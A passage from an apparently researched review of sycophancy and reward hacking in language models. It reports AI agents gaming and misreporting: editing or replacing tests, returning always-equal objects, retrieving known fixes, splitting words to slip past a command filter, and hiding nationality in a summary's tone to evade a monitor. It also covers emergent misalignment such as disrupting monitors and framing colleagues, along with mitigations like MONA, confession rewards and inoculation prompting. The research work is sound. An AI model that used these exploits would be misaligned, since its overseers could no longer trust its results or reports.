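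One of the largest increases came from a source unrelated to approval. The model OLMo 3's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final training stage that rewards answers a program can verify. Yang and colleagues don't explain the increase.

Sycophancy scores are also an imperfect proxy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that SycEval, one of the three tests that Yang and colleagues used, varies the timing and strength of the user's objection at the same time. It also cites evidence that scores change substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that most studies rely on automatic judges nobody has checked against human opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their judge, and it agreed with people on about 92% of examples.

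Yang and colleagues' result is still good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without a reward for approval, but it is less informative about the GPT-4o update. Their models had only 3 to 8 billion weights, and the preference training used fixed pairs of answers, so it didn't reward the models for discovering new ways to please people, as reinforcement learning on user ratings can. Much of the imitation data also came from larger commercial models that had already trained on human preferences. If those models had learned to flatter people for approval, the smaller ones could have learned to do so by copying them.

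## Automatic tests and what successful cheating teaches (from 2025)

Developers now train language models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, partly because flattery can win over a user but can't make a broken program pass its tests. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the checker compares the model's final answer with a stored one. In programming, it runs unit tests, short programs that each check one thing the code should do.

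These checks seemed hard to exploit. A reward model predicts what people would like, and its predictions go wrong on unfamiliar text, so gibberish can earn a high score. A unit test runs the code, so the length and tone of an answer make no difference. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained a coding model, calls this "a reliable and scalable learning signal".

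But a test can contain mistakes too. The Qwen team had language models write the tests for many of its tasks, and kept the tests that agreed best with a majority of independently written solutions. If most of the solutions share a mistake, the chosen test will require the same mistake.

A model's access to its environment is a bigger problem. A model that only writes a function can at most exploit gaps in what the tests cover, but a coding agent that can open files, run commands and use the internet can also edit the tests or look up the answer. GenProg's programs could tamper with files only by chance, whereas a language model has already learned what test files are for.

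### Looking up the fix

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks test whether an agent can fix real bugs from projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A project's stored history can include the original programmers' later fix. The Qwen team removed obvious traces of this later history before training, but as training went on, agents learned to reconnect the project to GitHub or download a fresh copy of it.

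The agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team left them connected and added a blocker. It rejected any command containing both a link to the project and a word associated with downloading, and told the agent the action was prohibited. The team then compared training curves with and without the blocker, using scores on the SWE-bench Verified problem set. Without the blocker, the agent learned to retrieve the correct fix with a variety of commands as it became more capable. With the blocker, the average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130, and the team found by reading transcripts that the hacking had effectively stopped.

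Without the blocker, copied fixes inflate the scores. The blocker may be fragile because it looks for particular words, and further training could favour commands that avoid them.

Other developers have seen the same behaviour. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) counted commands that search a project's later history, and found that Qwen3-32B used them during training when that history was still available. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

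### How often models cheat

METR, an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, reported in June 2025 how often reward hacking occurred under different instructions. Rogero reproduces the figures:

| Added instruction | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

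None of these requests had much effect, but a threat of disqualification might. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, OpenAI's o3 model hacked a task from METR's RE-Bench in all ten runs. Clearer instructions that it had to train a model and could not copy the reference model didn't help. Adding a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the hacking to three runs in ten. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the project's author considers the method brittle.

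In May 2026 METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to hack the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. That rate applies to particular, difficult tasks, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes agents as routinely taking deceptive or unauthorised actions on hard tasks in order to finish them or appear to. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

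Measuring how often a model cheats usually requires someone to judge which solutions were honest. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this because no honest solution can pass its tests. In some tasks one altered test contradicts the specification, and in others two tests contradict each other. On problems from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test contradicted the specification and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, it cheated 2.9% of the time when one test contradicted the specification.

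Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions prohibited. OpenAI's models also wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

Instructions made a large difference on contradictory LiveCodeBench tests, where GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Under the strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench problems, the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

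Some of this cheating may come from confusion about what the user wants. A programmer who finds one test that contradicts the specification might reasonably suspect that the specification is wrong. That would help explain why GPT-5 cheated less when two tests contradicted each other, since at least one test then had to be wrong. It would also explain why some agents cheated far less when they could end the task by flagging it for a person. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. But confusion can't explain why agents edited tests they had explicitly been told to leave alone.

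Hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made them worse at the original, solvable problems. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those problems, but it stopped cheating mainly in models that had cheated by editing the tests.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

In *ImpossibleBench*, models that did better on the original problems generally cheated more. Claude was the exception, since its newer and more capable models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero notes that Cursor also found more cheating in more capable models, except among the GPT models. In June 2026, METR recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

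Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Agents could see tests of each feature separately, but not the tests that combined features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure of hacking is

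gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, but weaker models passed fewer hidden ones, so the gap between their two pass rates was larger. The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

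One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is clearly an exploit. But many of the gaps may not involve cheating. An agent that honestly builds each part of a database but fails to make the parts work together also has a gap. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking because the specification required the parts to work together. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate quality, but a poor measure of how willing a model is to cheat.

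The benchmarks may give conflicting results because only some of them allow an honest solution. On an impossible test, greater ability can only help a model find a dishonest solution, while on an ordinary task it also makes honest success more likely. Suppose a weak model solves 40% of tasks honestly and cheats successfully on 30% of the rest, while a strong one solves 90% honestly and cheats successfully on 60% of the rest. The strong model cheats on 6% of all tasks and the weak one on 18%, even though the strong model is twice as likely to cheat when it is stuck. If developers give the strong model harder work, its overall cheating rate will rise. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that hadn't hacked standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions.

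### From cheating to emergent misalignment

Models that learn to cheat in one setting often cheat in others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a testbed with a loophole and then gave them HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. One model with 7 billion weights had a hacking rate of 3% before training and 38% afterwards. Another model's rate rose from 3% after learning from examples to 17% after reinforcement learning. Larger models and those specialised in code were more susceptible. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* found that exploits a model learned in five flawed games carried over to new tasks, and that a second model could acquire them by training on data from the first.

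Learning to cheat might also change how a model behaves when there is no test to pass. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and some then produced malicious advice and statements that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect from reward hacking, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model rarely discovered the hacks on its own, so they either described the hacks in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and research papers, that mentioned them. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning.

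Once the model had learned to hack, the researchers used six evaluations to test for misbehaviour elsewhere, including general questions and situations in which the model could disrupt a monitor, sabotage work or frame a colleague. Misalignment increased strongly and consistently in all six. Training on the documents alone had not caused this increase. Rogero adds that later training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Misalignment increased less when the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable.

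### An attempt to reproduce the result

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly because Anthropic's model and coding tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with programming-contest problems and open models, using two sizes each of OLMo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A model could cheat on the tests by returning an object whose equality check always returned true, by ending the program early with a success code, or by adding a settings file that changed the reported results.

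When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most training settings. When the models instead got this information from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both OLMo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows the prompted runs with the most serious misalignment and all the document runs in which the model learned to hack. The overall score is the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the six evaluations.

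| Model | Source of knowledge | Overall score | Disrupts monitor | Frames colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, no KL penalty | Prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| OLMo 7B, with KL penalty | Prompt | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| OLMo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| OLMo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| OLMo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
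| OLMo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| OLMo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The results behind the average varied widely between evaluations. In the highest-scoring run in the table, framing a colleague accounts for more than four-fifths of the total. Only 1% to 8% of answers to the two sets of general questions were judged misaligned, and the published figures imply almost no misalignment in the remaining two evaluations. Golechha and colleagues had also made the scoring stricter, because the original judges sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from small models as misalignment.

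Hacking didn't cause all of the misalignment, either. The documents alone raised the overall scores of OLMo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. OLMo 7B drifted slightly towards misalignment even when trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. When Golechha and colleagues trained OLMo 32B on insecure code, as Betley's team had done with other models, its overall score rose by only about 4 points. These models may therefore be less prone to broad misalignment whatever its source, or the evaluations may be less sensitive to it.

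### Hacking without broad misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the hints. They trained the open models GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on many coding environments with different loopholes, and the models found the hacks themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before trying one. The researchers thought that no single trick would work everywhere in one of the environments, but both models found one by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi also split a forbidden word in two to get past a filter that searched for it.

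The trained models also cheated more in unfamiliar environments, though less than Yudelson and Ivanov expected. They often tried the first exploit they came up with and gave up if it failed. Training did not increase misalignment on the six evaluations from Anthropic's study. Scores were close to zero apart from some monitor disruption by Kimi, which also occurred before training. Several other tests of character gave no clear results. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training that hacking was evil and forbidden, but the hacking soon returned and the misalignment scores didn't change.

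| Study | Models | How they learned of the hacks | Coding tasks | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Prompt or documents | Anthropic's own | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompt or documents | Contest problems, three hacks | Some, inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 | Discovery during training | Varied, many hacks | Almost none |

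MacDiarmid's and Golechha's teams saw misalignment in their prompted runs as well as in the runs with documents, so the documents aren't necessary to produce it. They might still contribute by teaching a model that "reward hacking" is one trait, which it then associates with malicious characters, but a prompt that describes the hacks could have a similar effect.

The choice of model explains part of the difference between the two open studies. Both used GPT-OSS 120B, whose misalignment barely increased in Golechha and colleagues' prompted runs. Their highest misalignment scores came from OLMo, which Yudelson and Ivanov didn't train. But GPT-OSS and Kimi both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples in the style of Betley's study.

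The variety of tricks may also matter. A model may learn something general about itself if it uses the same three tricks everywhere, but only a set of techniques if each task needs a different trick. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this plausible but doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's. Nobody has tested the ingredients one at a time, so the cause is still unknown. Published results may also overstate how easily the effect occurs. One commenter on their post knew of several private attempts to produce misalignment by teaching reward hacking. These attempts failed and so were not published.

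### Learning what the evaluator accepts

A model must learn what a test will accept before it can exploit the test deliberately. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked this learning throughout training. They trained a coding model with 14 billion weights on contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests with the same three loopholes, and did not tell the model about the loopholes. They measured the goal with a complete set of tests that they never used in training.

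At regular points during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the training tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution could pass. Two other language models graded its replies. The model could judge correctness from about step 27, predict acceptance from step 47 and explain exploits from step 103, but it began hacking frequently only at about step 164. By the end, its solutions scored 0.86 on the incomplete tests and 0.12 on the complete ones, the latter down from 0.49 around step 100.

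These answers helped predict later cheating. Versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but understood the exploits well were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. The figure was only 25% for versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but understood the exploits poorly.

The model's descriptions of its own hacks also changed during training. At step 40, its reasoning described 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it described only 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. Many early hacks therefore look like mistakes that happened to earn a reward, but later in training the model could recognise hacks as failures.

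Beigi and colleagues then copied the model at step 180, when it was hacking about 40% of the time, and changed the reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the copies exploited the third. When they switched to the complete tests, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. After 80 steps they restored the faulty tests, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164. A model that behaves well under a corrected reward may therefore still retain what it learned under the faulty one.

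An honest programmer also needs to know what a test accepts, so this knowledge isn't bad in itself. Suppressing the internal activity linked to it reduced hacking by 26 percentage points while barely affecting a separate measure of coding accuracy, which suggests the model used the knowledge to cheat. But the suppression also led to fewer partly correct solutions that passed the training tests and more ordinary failures.

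The same scores tracked misaligned answers to Betley's general questions, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across saved versions of the model. The model had no documents or hints, which weakens the idea that broad misalignment requires them. But both measures rose during training, so something else could have driven both. The knowledge score rose about 45 steps earlier, which makes it useful as a warning but doesn't establish that it caused the misalignment.

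### Following the grader or the user

A model that cheats may have learned a collection of tricks, or it may have learned to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two possibilities. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves the user behaves the same as one that serves the grader. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about what users want and what the grader rewards, so that the two conflicted.

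They could have put the conflicting wishes in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. Instead, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the alternative. The other learned the reverse. If R is how often the style appears in a copy's code, the measure is

gap = logit(R when the grader prefers the style) − logit(R when users prefer it),

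where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The comparison needs both parties because a model that hears only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, each of which they had trained to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. But in three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users, possibly because the original model already favoured the grader.

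They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favoured the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gap changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes. The increase in favouring the grader was clearer on some tasks than on others.

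A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
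| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents about a grader who rewards completion didn't make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty caused the large change, making the model keep its word even though its developer supposedly wanted the task done. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

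Training a model to hack also increased the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to alter tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models had learned something broader than the exploits themselves.

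This is a less sinister way for cheating to lead to deception. A model that follows the grader will lie or tell the truth depending on which it predicts will earn a reward. It has no particular reason to give malicious answers when they don't appear to be scored. That fits Yudelson and Ivanov's results, in which models sought reward more often after training but showed almost no misalignment where no reward was evident. It fits MacDiarmid's results less well, because they included misbehaviour in situations far removed from the coding tasks.

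Højmark and colleagues' evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the versions they tested were not the released model. The documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. On the promise task, both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing two copies removes some of this problem, so the difference between their rates is more reliable than the absolute rates.

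### Released models in 2026

Cheating also affects ordinary users. Rogero describes an August 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce, which searched real coding conversations for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection contained a severe case. That is far below the rates on hard benchmarks, perhaps because many everyday requests are easy enough to complete honestly.

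Developers have reported some improvement. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation and found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors flag only the misbehaviour they detect, so fewer flags could also mean that the misbehaviour was harder to detect. Researchers have found that some models can hide misconduct from monitors. Developers also disclosed security incidents involving models under evaluation in 2026.

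OpenAI is also comparing against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that cheated unusually often. In METR's June tests, it found ways to reveal one task's hidden tests and to extract hidden code describing the expected answer to another. Rogero notes that METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. A model with half as many flags could therefore still misbehave often.

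## Changing the signal so that deception pays less (2025 and 2026)

When developers notice a model hacking its reward, they usually change the reward so that the trick stops working. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025) that this only works if developers can detect the bad behaviour, which is harder when a model misleads its evaluator. Researchers have since tested better checks, as well as methods that don't depend on catching every hack.

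### Better checks

The Qwen team's earlier blocker looked for particular words in an agent's commands. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team used a monitor that read the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and opened files. The monitor reduced the reward when it found a suspicious pattern, such as opening the original programmers' fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read new attempts, and the team added recurring tricks to the monitor's patterns. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

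| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated. The true improvement is probably smaller than measured, because the same monitor both supplied the penalty and classified solutions as clean, so any trick missing from its list counted as honest work.

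After the team removed some obvious opportunities to cheat, but before it added the monitor, attempts that tampered with the evaluation code passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. This may be because agents tamper mainly when they are already stuck. Attempts that retrieved a finished solution still did better than average, passing 72% of the time.

Observing more of what a model produces also helps. When the team trained models to build web pages, judges that saw only code and screenshots rewarded longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser gave better results on test tasks, and code length stayed stable. The browser served a similar purpose to the white lines that helped evaluators see whether a robot was really holding a ball.

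Judges also need checking, so the team built an agent to grade whole programs and compared its choices with the results of existing tests. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired a program's bugs before grading it. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which the judge picked the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%.

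The Qwen team wants a check that is practical to run at the scale of training, reflects what the user wants and stays reliable when a model is optimised to pass it. Most existing checks meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust but cover little of what a user wants. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow and expensive to judge every attempt.

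The team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve. It cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program behaves in a given way. The theorem is weak support, because a checker can reject any program it can't verify. The better argument is that users often can't state all their requirements until they see a program that violates one.

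Developers can look for such programs in advance. *Multi-step SWE* tested its own checks against submissions designed to earn the reward without doing the work. One resulting check reads a software version from the running application, because an agent could fake the number in a settings file. The attacker doesn't have to be as capable as the model in training. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), weaker models such as GPT-5.6-Luna improved checks enough that stronger agents' attacks succeeded less often.

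A more accurate judge still makes errors that training can exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges that graded medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. One agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the other 92%. Training with the weaker judge sharply raised the scores that judge gave, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge reduced this gap, but throughout training it still gave credit that the panel rejected.

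Developers can also penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, but this may teach the model to evade the detector instead of being honest.

### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent that takes many steps can use the early ones to influence how its evaluator judges the later ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. At step i, the agent learns to maximise

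rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. (Many systems give later rewards less weight.) Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), drops the later rewards. An overseer instead estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent learns to maximise

rᵢ + approvalᵢ.

The overseer has to make this estimate without using the action's actual results. The agent can still learn long plans, but training favours only those whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

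One of the three test environments was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The task was meant to end when the camera detected the first box falling in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then score with both. If the honest route takes 10 moves and the dishonest one 30, the agent earns 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera gets no credit for the second box and is rewarded only if the overseer approves of it.

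The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and code that passed them. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but results on thorough hidden tests were better.

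In the last environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the change didn't affect it.

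The monitor did not cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used the hidden code. Even before training, the model had tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Expert players first took the move for a mistake, and a MONA overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and tests in such small environments can't measure how much ability a capable agent would lose.

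MONA also does not address single-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering a user in one reply or a coding model copying the expected outputs into its program. An agent can also mislead the overseer, so it still gains by making a step look more useful than it is.

The protection also fails if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used its score as the approval. The model learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. Developers who use MONA therefore have to give up trying an action and seeing what happens, which is an easy and accurate source of feedback.

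### A separate reward for honest reports

Unlike these methods, OpenAI's work on confessions rewards a model for admitting that it has cheated. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

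A small example shows why the two scores need to be separate. Suppose a model has cheated on a task worth 1 point, and a judge gives another point for any report it believes. The judge recognises a false denial with probability d. If the model loses the task point whenever its cheating comes to light, the expected scores are

confession: 1, denial: 2(1 − d).

Lying is then better unless the judge catches at least half of the false denials. If the model keeps the task point whatever it reports, the scores are

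confession: 2, denial: 2 − d.

Confessing is now better than lying even if the judge catches only a few lies. This remedy removes a penalty for telling the truth, whereas the signalling cost in the Sidney game makes lying less attractive.

A model could still game this reward, because the confession is another proxy and its score depends on what the judge accepts. Where d is zero, the judge can't recognise a certain kind of cheating, and a denial earns as much as a confession. The model might then learn to confess only what the judge could have found anyway. If the judge accepts every confession, a model can also earn the point by admitting things it hasn't done, which makes its reports less useful as warnings.

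Separate scoring also leaves the reward for cheating unchanged. Developers can use the confessions to find and fix faulty tests, but if they deduct points on the tasks where the model confessed, it again has an incentive to lie.

Penalties based on self-reports can have other side effects. *hacktrace* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for signs of cheating as coding models reported on their work, and penalised the models when the probe found any. Some models then stopped giving solutions at all, perhaps because the penalty on honest code exceeded the reward for passing. This didn't happen with a probe fitted to more complete labels.

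*Split Personality Training* also raises the concern that confession training could make the model worse at its tasks, because it changes the weights the model uses for them. The paper puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights, which are switched off while the model does its tasks. Training the reporter then can't affect how well the model does them, but someone still has to judge whether the reports are true.

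Ordinary task rewards can also discourage honesty about uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses a point and admitting ignorance still earns 0, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check before training whether a verifiable reward will lead a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids this. Its experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, so it is unclear whether the check works for larger models or open-ended questions.

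### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Inoculation prompting is meant to change what a model learns from reward hacking without changing the reward. The developer adds a sentence to the training prompt saying, for example, that reward hacking is acceptable in this task. Training still rewards successful hacks. The developer leaves the sentence out when testing or releasing the model.

The idea is that a hack normally goes against what the user wants, so a model rewarded for hacking may learn to be an assistant that disregards people's wishes. If the prompt permits the hack, an obedient assistant could use it too, so training should be less likely to change the model's general character.

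MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this in their experiment on Anthropic's coding tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. But the tests for misalignment left out the sentence that had permitted hacking, so they could have missed misbehaviour that depends on it.

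Dubiński and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden misbehaviour in models trained on examples. In one experiment they trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The resulting models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format of those 90 answers. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When that instruction was absent from the test prompt, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time.

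When the researchers restored the instruction, the persona returned at a rate close to 100%. In some models, the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. These models had apparently associated the behaviour more with the prompt's wording than with its meaning. In a similar experiment with insecure code, even an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking" brought out misaligned answers.

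Diluting bad data with harmless data can also hide misalignment, as adding safety data did in the user-feedback experiments. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations worked better, with a rate of 0.41% when the prompt asked for a Python string.

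Unlike the models in these experiments, Anthropic's models learn from their own attempts and reason before answering, which probably helps. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. The exact inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Some of that reduction may have come from the format, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the markers around it.

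Reward hacking may also be easier to inoculate against than lies or a Nazi persona, because it is less strongly associated with malice. These experiments show that a good score on ordinary prompts doesn't rule out hidden misalignment. None of them used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much hidden misalignment remains in Claude.

Developers can't test every prompt, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a way to narrow the search for those that bring back suppressed behaviour. Prompts brought back more of it when they produced internal activity closer to the inoculation prompt's, and this similarity predicted their effect better than similarity in wording did. The method should help with sentences that developers added themselves, but not with bad training data they don't know about.

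### Putting the strategy into words

Training normally stores what a model has learned in billions of weights, which nobody can read directly. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, kept the weights fixed and optimised the model's written instructions instead, so any strategy the process found had to work through the text of the prompt.

They used GEPA, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that keeps a pool of prompts. It repeatedly selects one for a small model to use on a batch of tasks. A more capable model then reads the results and rewrites the prompt. If the new version earns a higher reward on the same batch, it joins the pool. GEPA selects the prompts to rewrite from those that do best on at least one task, which makes one early success less likely to dominate the search.

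Biddulph and Carroll tested three environments with faulty rewards:

- **Hinted questions:** half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favoured that answer.
- **Targeted sycophancy:** users described delusional ideas. The reward favoured agreement with users who trusted AI and sensible advice for those who didn't, much as in the earlier experiment with gullible users.
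- **Word chains:** the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The judge read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

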